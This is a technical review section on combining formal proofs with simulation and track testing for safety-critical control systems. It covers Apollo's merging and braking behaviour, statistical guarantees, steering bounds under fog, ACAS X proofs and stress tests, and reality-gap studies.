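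Li and colleagues argue that a rational driving system that merges safely at the critical gap will also merge safely at any larger gap. If that were true, a tester who had checked the critical cases could skip all the easier ones. This would greatly reduce the testing needed, much as Arief and colleagues do by assuming that any scenario more extreme than a failing one also fails.

Apollo didn't behave this way. When it started from rest at the merging point, the critical values were 59.5 m to the arriving car and 0 m to the car ahead. With the arriving car at 85 m, Apollo waited. At 95 m or more, it merged safely if the car ahead was at least 5 m away. With the arriving car at 90 m, the result depended oddly on the car ahead. Apollo merged safely when that car was 5 to 30 m away and waited when it was 35 to 85 m away. At 90 m or more, Apollo waited until the arriving car reached the merging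 point, then drove into its side.

More space ahead turned a safe run into a crash, and the crash occurred well inside the region that the calculation classed as easy. The researchers found the crash because they also tested a grid of larger gaps and refined the grid where Apollo changed from waiting to merging. They would have missed it if they had trusted the rationality principle and tested only the critical values.

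In a lane change at 10 m/s, the critical gap to the arriving car was 89.6 m. Apollo sometimes began the change when the gap was only 60 m, and the arriving car hit it. In other lane changes, Apollo's software failed, or its car stopped halfway and blocked the lane. Li and colleagues tested Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators, and report accidents, software failures or traffic violations across the four systems.

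The braking measurements show another difficulty in proving such a system safe. Speed and distance alone don't determine whether Apollo can stop in time, because it builds up its braking force gradually. It needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. When it has slowed to 15 m/s during that stop, it needs only another 20.4 m, but a car that begins braking at 15 m/s needs 31.7 m. A proof would therefore also have to track how long the car has been braking.

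The simulator gave the driving systems the positions of the other vehicles directly, so the tests covered decisions but not perception. The arriving car also ran the tested software and could slow down to let the merging car in. This explains some safe merges at gaps below the critical value, which might have been unsafe with a driver less willing to yield.

### A statistical guarantee in place of a proof

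Apollo's behaviour shows how hard it is to predict a driving system from a few equations. QuantiVA, which divides a traffic scenario into safer and less safe parts, learns its model from simulations instead. Its developers applied it to InterFuser, one of the neural-network driving systems that Naziri and Stocco tested. A scenario had 12 parameters, eight of which described the weather and the sun. The specification required the car to stay at least 0.2 m from other road users.

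QuantiVA trains a small neural network to predict the smallest distance in a run and uses the largest prediction error on a set of samples as an allowance. If that allowance is 1.3 m and a verifier proves that the network never predicts less than 1.5 m, the car should stay at least 0.2 m away. The proof covers every input to the small network, but the allowance holds, with 99.9% confidence, for at least 99% of scenarios.

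If the verifier cannot prove this, QuantiVA runs more simulations where the predictions are poor. If that doesn't help, it halves the scenario space along the parameter with the greatest influence on the prediction and treats each half separately. In one emergency-braking scenario, a split by the height of the sun reduced the error allowance from 8.21 m to 1.32 m. Each part ends up in one of three classes:

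- The small network is proved safe with its error allowance.
- The proof fails, but no sampled run violates the specification, which gives only a statistical limit of 1% on violations.
- At least one sampled run violates the specification.

The developers suggest that testers could use the result to decide which scenarios are safe enough to skip. However, their own evolutionary search, limited to 14 days, found failures that a tester would have missed by skipping a scenario. The search covered the emergency-braking scenarios and those where the car follows a pedestrian. In one pedestrian scenario, which was in the second class as a whole, it found six failures in about 3,150 runs. None of the six lay in the part of that scenario that belonged to the first class.

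Even the first class differs from a proven region, because QuantiVA's guarantee allows exceptions in up to 1% of scenarios. In the earlier formula for the overall failure rate, δ is therefore 0.01. If the skipped region has a probability of 90%, the upper limit on the failure rate can't fall below 0.9%.

A smaller δ requires more simulations. Limiting exceptions to one in a million at 99.9% confidence would take about 6.9 million clean samples, the same number as plain testing. Labelling a region "safe" by sampling therefore doesn't reduce the number of simulations needed. The 1% also refers to the distribution the samples come from, which may differ from real driving.

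Simulation took an average of 390 hours per scenario, or 99.98% of QuantiVA's total time. Its poor predictions may have been its most useful result, because they exposed a fault in InterFuser. Where the small network could not learn InterFuser's behaviour, the developers found that the car was stopping in the middle of the road for red lights that were far away or didn't exist. A search for collisions would tend to rate these runs as safe.

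### Bounding the steering between two images

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) made the most direct attempt to prove something about a camera-based driving network. They trained four small networks to steer a car in CARLA at a constant 20 mph, two on a highway and two on a main road with tighter corners. On each road, they trained one network only in clear weather and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun.

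At points along each route, the researchers captured one clear image and one with, say, full fog from exactly the same position. They then defined every blend of the two as

blend = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

A single number s thus replaces thousands of pixels. The verifier divides the range of s into 16 pieces and passes each piece through the network as an interval. As with RampoNN's bounds, the resulting range contains every steering command the network can give for any blend, but it may be wider than necessary.

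The limit on steering error comes from calculating how far the car would drift. A constant steering error e at speed v moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by v²T²e/(2L) in T seconds. The car has 0.67 m to spare on each side of its lane, so with T = 1.85 seconds, the largest acceptable error is about 0.84 degrees. The verifier averages the steering change caused by fog over the whole route and certifies the network if this average can't exceed the limit, even if s takes a different value at every point.

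The table compares the result with simulated laps at the full strength of each condition. It leaves out clear weather, where the change is zero by definition.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
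| Main road, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Main road, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

The two methods agree in ten of twelve cases, and no certified network left its lane. The highway results are weaker evidence than the main-road results, because the researchers chose T = 1.85 s by looking at when cars left the lane on the highway and then used the same value on the main road.

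The two disagreements arise because the set includes sequences of fog or darkness that, as Ghalan and colleagues acknowledge, no single drive in the simulator could produce. For the network trained in all conditions, no single strength of fog or darkness exceeded the limit on the main road. Only a sequence that changed from point to point and always pushed the steering the same way exceeded it. These mistakes are safe because a tester who used the certificates to divide the work would still have to drive both cases.

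Verification also showed that the thickest fog is not always the worst. For the network trained only in clear weather, full fog on the main road changed the average steering by 0.69 times the limit, but a blend with s = 0.41 changed it by 1.01 times the limit. With low sun, the change was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. Checking only the full-strength images would have certified both cases, even though the car left its lane in both.

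The laps do not show that the failures lay between the test cases, as Ghalan and colleagues conclude. The car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated change was within the limit, so the criterion missed these two failures at the strength at which they occurred. One possible explanation is that the car drifted away from where the researchers had captured the images and then received pictures outside the verified set. Laps at intermediate strengths would test the conclusion, and the researchers plan further driving tests of this kind.

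Averaging over the route can also hide dangerous errors. The main-road calculation uses 133 points about 1.6 s apart. If fog caused a steering error of ten times the limit at two neighbouring points and none elsewhere, the average would be only 0.15 of the limit, and the verifier would certify the network. But without a correction, the car would leave its lane in about 0.6 s. The researchers tried using the worst single point instead, but this rejected networks that drove well. The verifier proves the interval for each set of blends, but the claim that a low enough average keeps the car in its lane is a prediction that fits the laps the researchers drove.

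The certificate also measures only the change from the network's own clear-weather steering, which may be imperfect. In the certified low-sun case on the main road, the car used its entire margin of 0.67 m. A half-and-half blend of a clear and a foggy image may look different from real fog of half the density.

One calculation takes a few minutes on a graphics processor, about as long as driving one case in the simulator. It covers a continuous range of strengths, whereas testing just ten strengths at each of the 133 points would mean 10¹³³ combinations. The researchers kept the networks small, between about 5,000 and 102,000 units, because the calculation needs more computation as the network grows. The networks controlled only the steering, and the specification included no other traffic. Even for such a narrow task, testers can use the bounds to choose which weather conditions to drive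 first, but the bounds don't yet justify leaving any out.

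## Case study: aircraft collision avoidance, both proved and stress-tested

Two aircraft approaching each other are much easier to model than city traffic. A few equations describe their motion, and the specification is the rule given earlier that they must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. A violation is known in aviation as a near mid-air collision.

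ACAS X is collision-avoidance software that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace TCAS, which has been in service since 1993. It tracks nearby aircraft and, when it predicts a conflict, gives the pilot an advisory such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". Advisories concern only vertical speed. When no action is needed, ACAS X shows "clear of conflict".

The advisories come from a large table that scores every possible advisory for each combination of distance, height difference, speeds and previous advisory. The designers calculated these scores in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, counting a near-collision as a large loss and an alert as a small one. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between neighbouring entries and chooses the advisory with the highest score. Because the designers allowed some risk in exchange for fewer alerts,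 knowing how the table was designed is not enough to tell where its advice is safe.

One group of researchers proved in which states each advisory is safe and compared the result with version 13 of the table. Another group searched for near-collisions in software that used the same version, so we can ask what the proof would have removed from that search.

### When an advisory is provably safe

The table has too many entries to verify directly, so in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues started from the physics. They call the aircraft with ACAS X the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder.

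Suppose the ownship receives an advisory to climb. Its pilot may climb harder than the advisory requires, so the worst case is the slowest climb that still complies. On that path, the ownship accelerates upward at a = g/4 until it reaches the target speed u, then climbs steadily. If its vertical speed starts at v, below u, its height gain H(t) after t seconds is

vt + at²/2 while it accelerates, and ut − (u − v)²/(2a) afterwards.

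All speeds and heights are relative to the intruder. Let r be the horizontal distance, c the closing speed and h the intruder's starting height above the ownship. The advisory is safe if, at every time t,

|r − ct| > 500 or H(t) > h + 100.

Whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, even the slowest permitted climb has put the ownship more than 100 feet above the intruder.

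For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 16,500 feet apart and closing at 800 feet per second. They will be 500 feet apart after 20 seconds. The advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model also allows for a pilot who responds late and may accelerate the wrong way at up to g/3 during the delay.

| Pilot's delay | Lowest possible position after 20 s | Provably safe? |
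|---|---|---|
| None | 461 ft above the intruder | Yes |
| 3 s | 174 ft above | Yes |
| 5 s | 143 ft below | No |

With a 5-second delay, the permitted paths range from 143 feet below the intruder to far above it, so some lead to a collision. A pilot who flew level for those 5 seconds would still pass 336 feet above the intruder.

The formula also covers encounters that are not head-on. Since neither aircraft turns in the model, the intruder's path relative to the ownship is a straight line. If that line passes 300 feet to one side of the ownship, the 500-foot limit in the formula shrinks to √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet. If it passes more than 500 feet to one side, every advisory is safe.

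Jeannin and colleagues wrote the model in a logic that combines program steps with differential equations. They proved that if every advisory satisfies the formula when ACAS X issues it, no near-collision can occur in the model, however often the advisory changes and however the pilot flies within the limits. They checked the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera. "Clear of conflict" counts as safe if some advisory would still be safe a second later. They also proved that the formula is equivalent to a list of simple inequalities, which a computer can check quickly for a given state.

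The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The intruder keeps a constant speed and direction, both horizontally and vertically.
- The ownship does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- There is only one intruder, and it has no collision-avoidance system.
- ACAS X knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly.
- The pilot complies within the assumed delay and with at least the assumed acceleration.

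### Comparing the formula with the table

The first comparison checked version 12's advice against the formula in 4,461,600 head-on states. The advice did not satisfy the formula in 44,306 of them (1.0%), including 11,524 in which no advisory would have satisfied it.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues then checked all 648.6 billion grid points of version 13. With a 3-second pilot delay, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3%), states where the table's advisory failed the formula but another advisory passed.

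That percentage may understate the problem. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports a later version of the comparison, which covered only the roughly 196 billion states whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict". It found almost as many counterexamples as the earlier one, between 14.8 and 15.5 billion depending on the assumptions about the pilot. Nearly all the counterexamples therefore seem to lie in these states, where they make up about 8%. With a 3-second delay and accelerations up to g/3, another 11.6 billion states had no provably safe advisory. The table's advice was provably safe in the remaining 86%.

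In one counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 33 feet per second. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second, and the two will pass in 20 seconds. Without an advisory, the ownship would climb 660 feet and pass 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at once climbs only another 68 feet and passes 32 feet below the intruder, which is a near-collision. Jeannin and colleagues traced a similar case mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would pass. The ACAS X developers had independently found the same kind of behaviour in simulations.

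Many counterexamples are harmless because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary. When the researchers turned many of the counterexamples into test encounters, the full system resolved many of them this way. They then proved a less strict condition, which an advisory meets if a later one could still prevent a near-collision. Under the same pilot assumptions, this reduced the number of counterexamples from 15 billion to 278 million, about 54-fold.

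In one of the remaining cases, the ownship is descending at 2,000 feet per minute and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent, though an advisory to climb would have prevented a near-collision. Its strongest descent advisory is only 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder keeps gaining on the ownship and no later descent advisory can prevent the near-collision.

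The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores. It covers the grid points but not the interpolated values between them, where ACAS X may choose an advisory that is not the best one at any neighbouring point. It also leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those to coordinate with other aircraft. The table has therefore been tested very thoroughly against the formula in the theorem, but not proved to match it.

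### Stress tests of the same version

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues searched the complete software for its most likely near-collisions. They ran it in a simulator where every aircraft had ACAS X. For encounters between two aircraft, a statistical model based on US radar data supplied the starting positions and the pilots' intended manoeuvres. The simulated pilots always obeyed advisories, responding to the first after 5 seconds and to later ones after 3 seconds, and the sensors had no noise. The search could therefore vary only the pilot actions that no advisory dictated, including turns.

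The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. Plain sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. As with other guided searches, these figures are not failure rates.

Plain sampling finds near-collisions when it can also draw new starting positions. Lee and colleagues cite an evaluation of a later ACAS X version on 5.96 million encounters, with a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000. If every encounter has equal weight, that is about 1,000 near-collisions. Guided search is better for finding out how a particular encounter could go wrong.

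Most of the near-collisions had several causes. In one, two aircraft turned toward each other and crossed in altitude while one pilot was still reacting to an advisory to climb. That pilot then started climbing from below the other aircraft, and a reversal of the advisory came too late.

The most likely reported example with three aircraft exposed a flaw in how ACAS X coordinates them. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to climb and the other to descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In this case all three received conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

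### Searching for failures that TCAS avoids

Regulators deciding whether ACAS X should replace TCAS also need to know where the new system does worse. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues run two simulators side by side, one for each system, with the same random seeds. The search gets a bonus when ACAS X has a near-collision and an equal penalty when TCAS does. It also gets a higher reward for more likely runs.

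Using version 15 of ACAS X, Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each.

| | Runs with a near-collision | Starting positions involved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

Runs from the same starting position are often similar, so the second column is the fairer comparison. If both systems were equally prone to such failures, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 10 versus 22 about 5% of the time. ACAS X also had fewer near-collisions in large random simulations, by 17% to 54% depending on the set of encounters.

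ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids needless alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or turning fast. TCAS had trouble with reversing its advisories. In one run, it issued advisories just as two aircraft crossed in altitude, so obeying them brought the aircraft back together. TCAS then reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots reacted. The new manoeuvres led to a third crossing and a near-collision.

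### Sorting the near-collisions by the proof

By the theorem, a near-collision can occur only if an advisory failed the formula or an assumption did not hold. The classification below is this report's own, based on the published descriptions of the ACAS X runs. The likelihoods are probability densities, not probabilities, but they can be used to roughly rank similar encounters.

| Near-collision | Likelihood of the example | Relation to the proof |
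|---|---|---|
| Aircraft cross in altitude during the pilot's delay | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Breaks an assumption: both aircraft turn |
| Pilot first manoeuvres against the advisory | Not given | Outside the proven region if the ownship's pilot does it within the acceleration limit; breaks an assumption if the intruder's does |
| One aircraft turns fast, the other descends fast | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Breaks an assumption: a turn |
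| Sudden climb or descent as the aircraft pass | Not given | Same as for a pilot who manoeuvres against the advisory |
| One aircraft caught between two others | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Breaks an assumption: two intruders |
| Three aircraft receive conflicting messages | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | Breaks an assumption: two intruders |
| High vertical speeds (TCAS avoids it) | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | Breaks an assumption: a turn |
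| Turn during a fast climb (TCAS avoids it) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | Breaks an assumption: a turn |
| Turns only (TCAS avoids it) | 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | Breaks an assumption: turns |

Equipping both aircraft with ACAS X also breaks an assumption, but this is often harmless. If the ownship climbs and the intruder accelerates downward, the aircraft separate as if the ownship had climbed harder, which the inequalities allow. A turn, or an intruder that accelerates in the wrong direction, can invalidate the guarantee.

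The simulator's pilot delays were fixed, so none of the near-collisions involved a pilot who responded later than the rules allow for. A 5-second response is longer than the 3 seconds assumed in the 2015 comparison, but the 2016 comparison also covered 5 seconds. Neither project examined a pilot who takes ten seconds or ignores the advisory, so combining them would not have covered those cases.

The 2016 comparison indicates how much the pilot's behaviour during the delay matters. With no delay, 10.4 billion states had no provably safe advisory. A 5-second delay raised the number to 11.0 billion if the pilot kept an almost constant vertical speed, and to 13.5 billion if the pilot could accelerate at up to g/2.

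### What removal would have kept and lost

The simplest way to apply the proof is to remove from the search every starting position in which the advice satisfies the formula. This would keep positions from which the ownship's pilot could, within the model's limits, cause a near-collision by manoeuvring against an advisory, because the formula accounts for such manoeuvres.

Removing positions that the straight-line model counts as safe would make the search miss failures that begin with a turn. In the turns-only example, the aircraft start out heading away from each other. The model counts this position as safe because they would never meet flying straight, but they turn and nearly collide 40 seconds later. Removing this position would have hidden one of the weaknesses that the comparison with TCAS was meant to find. The search would also exclude aircraft on parallel tracks 2,000 feet apart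 for the same reason.

A stricter tester would skip a run only if all the assumptions hold until the aircraft have passed. This would miss none of these failures, but it would skip almost no runs. The search can change the pilots' turns and climbs every second, so the intruder flies perfectly straight in hardly any run. The share s of the search's runs that the proof covers is therefore close to zero.

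Removing the states with provably safe advice would save more in tests of straight flight. If a tester sampled the 196 billion states uniformly, testing only the remaining 14% would take about a seventh as many runs. The saving in real traffic would depend on how often each state occurs.

Jeannin and colleagues came closest to combining the two methods. They used counterexamples found through the proof as test encounters for the full system, but did not exclude the proven states from a search. The formula could also help after a stress test. If every advisory before a near-collision satisfied it, engineers would know to look for something that broke the proof's assumptions, such as a turn, instead of a bad table entry.

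### Proofs that let the intruder manoeuvre

A proof with weaker assumptions would cover more of the encounters being searched. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treat the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The ownship's pilot chooses a vertical acceleration without knowing the intruder's choice, and the intruder may then increase the risk of collision. The researchers identify conditions under which the ownship can always avoid a collision, and they checked the proofs by computer.

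A proof has to limit how the intruder can maneuver, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. Suppose both aircraft start at the same height and vertical speed, and the ownship accelerates upward at g/4. Ignoring limits on climb speed, it gains 100 feet in about 5 seconds if the intruder holds its vertical speed. This takes about 7 seconds if the intruder also accelerates upward at g/8, and at g/4 the two stay at the same height. The more freedom a proof gives the intruder, the earlier the ownship has to act, and the fewer states the proof can cover.

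The game theorem also guarantees less than the earlier one. Jeannin and colleagues prove that every way of obeying a safe advisory avoids a near-collision. Cleaveland and colleagues prove only that at least one suitable manoeuvre exists, and the pilot may choose a different one. As with the invariant sets for cruise control, a tester can use such a result to identify avoidable failures, but still has to test whether the system and its pilot avoid them.

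## Track tests and simulator comparisons: whether the results transfer

The tests of cars and aircraft described so far all took place in simulators. A proven scenario can still fail on the road in two ways. The simulator may contradict the proof because it includes something the proof's model leaves out, such as brakes that build up force gradually. Or the simulator may contain the same mistake as the proof, as in the earlier example of braking on ice, so that only a road test reveals it.

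Let a be the share of proven scenarios that fail in the simulator, and b the share that pass in the simulator but fail on the road. The failure rate in the proven region, δ in the earlier bound, is then at most a + b. Errors like those of RampoNN's surrogate add to a. Simulated audit runs can reveal these errors but give no information about b.

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish false alarms, which waste engineers' time on failures that do not occur in reality, from false confidence, where the simulator misses real dangers. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, 76% try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, mainly by making traffic and sensor data more realistic. They warn that more realism does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests give the same verdict, which has to be checked by running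 the same test in both.

### A real car and a pedestrian dummy

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a Lincoln sedan running version 3.5 of Baidu's Apollo, both at a closed test site in California and in a detailed simulated copy of the site. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and walks on.

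They wrote the scenario in Scenic, a language whose programs define probability distributions over scenarios. The program varied the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 s), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 s). The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so this leaves 40 cm at the front.

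A tool called VerifAI drew 1,294 scenarios from the distribution and simulated them. About 2% violated the specification. The researchers plotted the results and chose seven cases for the track: two that had failed, three safe ones close to failing scenarios, and two safe ones with only safe neighbours. They left out a second group of failures, with long delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, and an operator started the platform by hand when a countdown ended.

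| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distances on the track (m) | Violations on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Borderline 1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Borderline 2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| Borderline 3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
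| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), including one collision with the dummy. Those that were safe in simulation were also safe in 14 of 15 track runs (93.3%). If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the simulator was useful for choosing track tests. But the samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 24% to 91% for the unsafe cases and from 68% to 99.8% for the safe ones.

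The 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation matter most for deciding which scenarios to remove from testing, because a tester might have skipped them. The one violation was a near miss in the third borderline case, whose simulated distance of 5.85 m was the second largest of the seven. A tester who skipped the most robust scenarios first would have dropped this case before the first "safe" one. The researchers classed it as borderline because failing scenarios lay nearby, and that was a better warning than its simulated distance. The two cases with only safe neighbours had no violations in five runs, but five clean runs only put an upper limit of 45% on the failure rate, and one of those runs came within 29 cm of a violation.

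Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes of the mismatches. The car's starting position varied with GPS error, and the manual trigger was imprecise. The simulated lidar produced fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in simulation and on the track. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely.

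To separate the trigger from the other causes, the researchers took the pedestrian's actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run again five times. They compared the car's real and simulated paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths in a mixture of metres and seconds. If this distance is small enough, a guarantee about the simulated path also holds for the real one. The average distance was 5 to 11, while the largest safety margin among the seven simulated cases was only 3.45 m. They conclude that the simulator is not accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

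The track recordings also suggest why Apollo failed. Before the collision, it stopped detecting the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four violations, it alternated between yielding and planning to go first. If a braking proof assumes prompt detection, it covers none of these failures.

### One small car tested in four ways

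A newer comparison, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), separates perception from the motion of the car. A small model car drove around obstacles on indoor tracks, using two different driving programs. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into commands. The other was modular, with separate parts for planning, control and detecting obstacles from depth measurements.

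They tested both programs in four set-ups. The first two were the real track and full simulation. In the third, the real car moved but received simulated sensor data. In the fourth, called mixed reality, the program received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table gives the number of failed runs in the three combinations where the results differed. In the other three, no run failed in any set-up.

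| Program and track | Real track | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, hard layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, hard layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Full simulation showed failures that did not occur on the track in the first row, and missed failures that did occur in the other two. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular program the true obstacle positions, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real track. The planner was therefore sound, and the failures came from perception. A proof that assumed correct obstacle positions would have held for the planner but not for the whole car, and the simulation results would have been consistent with the proof. In the notation above, a would be zero and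 b about one half.

With the same throttle commands, the simulated car also travelled 30% further than the real one, and its left turns were 45% tighter. These motion errors affected the results less than the errors in perception did. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in all six combinations, although each involved only three to eight runs. It also lets a tester place virtual obstacles in front of a real car, which would be a fairly safe way to audit proven scenarios.

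### Simulators that contradict one another

Track time is scarce, so testers often check one simulator against another. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which three lane-keeping networks would leave their lane. They used the simulators BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity, and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all five repeat runs in each simulator the search had not used.

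On average, only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator were valid. When the search ran every road in two simulators and favoured roads where failures occurred in both, 70% were valid. Part of this gain follows from the method, because those failures had already occurred in a second simulator. Single-simulator searches usually found more failures in total, and no pair of simulators was best for every network. With BeamNG and Donkey, about 98% of failures were valid for two of the networks, but only about 26% for the third.

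Repeating the same test in a simulator can also give different results. Sorokin and colleagues cite work by Amini and colleagues, who found that the same driving test quite often passes in one run and fails in another. Sorokin and colleagues do not give a separate rate for their own study. In a preliminary check, they drove 16 easy roads ten times each. No run failed, and the car's largest distance from the lane centre varied by less than 0.7 m. But the limit for a failure was 2.2 m, so a similar variation could change the verdict on a road where the car usually strays 1.8 m. Fremont and colleagues also saw different paths in identical tests, although their simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

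A classifier trained to predict when two simulators would disagree placed most disagreements between the roads that passed and those that failed. A proven scenario with a narrow margin is thus more likely to get a different verdict in another simulator. The researchers used the classifier to discard likely disagreements before simulating them, which usually raised the number of valid failures. Discarding them is risky for safety testing, because a failure that only one simulator reproduces may still be real.

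### SimFusion: when a cheap simulator is enough

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) save computation by predicting when two simulators will disagree. They first run a set of scenarios in both simulators and train a classifier to predict whether a scenario will get the same verdict in each. During an evolutionary search, they run a scenario in the simulator that needs less computation if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the other simulator if it is not.

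The experiments used two driving programs that also run on research vehicles. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian and react to a car cutting in, while the motion planner FrenetiX had to change lanes on a highway. The high-fidelity simulators modelled detailed physics, and the low-fidelity ones used simpler motion and skipped or simplified the sensors. The surrogate method predicted how dangerous a scenario would be and skipped the simulation when the prediction was clear. Every method had the same time limit on a given task. The table gives the average number of failures per search, all confirmed in the high-fidelity simulator.

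| Task | Cheap only | Costly only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as searching with the resource-intensive simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. It also found more kinds of failure on all three tasks. These comparisons exclude the initial training runs, which took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini.

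The researchers' own control experiment suggests that most of the gain came from mixing the simulators, though they credit the learned prediction. SimFusion's advantage over choosing a simulator at random for each scenario was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. On the lane-change task, that implies about 36 failures with random choice, more than twice the 16 found with the compute-intensive simulator alone.

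The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. These percentages overstate how well the results transfer, because both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. According to the paper's figures, the simulator that uses less compute raised more false alarms than it caught failures, so a program that passed every scenario without simulating it would have agreed with the other simulator more often.

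Sorokin and colleagues also took a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator, and so had never been run in the slower one, and ran them there. In the slower simulator, 20% failed on the pedestrian task and 16% on the lane-change task. These rates don't apply to ordinary driving, because the search favored dangerous scenarios. Missing these failures is acceptable if a team only wants to find many failures, but the team can't assume the skipped scenarios are safe.

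### Whether to test what is already proved

*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* describes proof, simulation and physical tests as three levels of evidence. The paper proposes using "corroborate" in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, in which a claim gains support when people try to refute it and fail. Its process would use simulation to try to overturn a proof by challenging its assumptions, and physical data to check the simulation.

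The researchers also turn rules from the UK Highway Code into automatic checks on simulation records. For a left turn, the program checks whether the car signalled and whether it stayed behind a cyclist. Such checks could expose the conflicts, mentioned earlier, between separately proven rules. The paper proposes a plan but reports no experiments, so it does not estimate how many false assumptions such tests would expose.

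This plan conflicts with the proposal to skip proven scenarios. The best argument for skipping them is that most are poor tests of the assumptions. Suppose the braking car decelerates at 5 m/s² instead of the assumed 6. At 20 m/s, it then needs 50 m to stop instead of 43.3 m, but a test from 140 m still ends safely. Only about 5% of the proven region by area becomes unsafe. A tester who picked proven scenarios at random would need about 55 runs for a 95% chance of a crash, whereas one run from 44 m would reveal the problem. One hard stop on an empty road would measure the braking directly.

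The best argument for testing scenarios in the proven region is that people can measure only the assumptions they have thought of. Measuring Apollo's brakes, for example, would not have predicted its crash while merging at a supposedly easy gap. A failure in the proven region also invalidates the proof for every other scenario that relies on the same false assumption.

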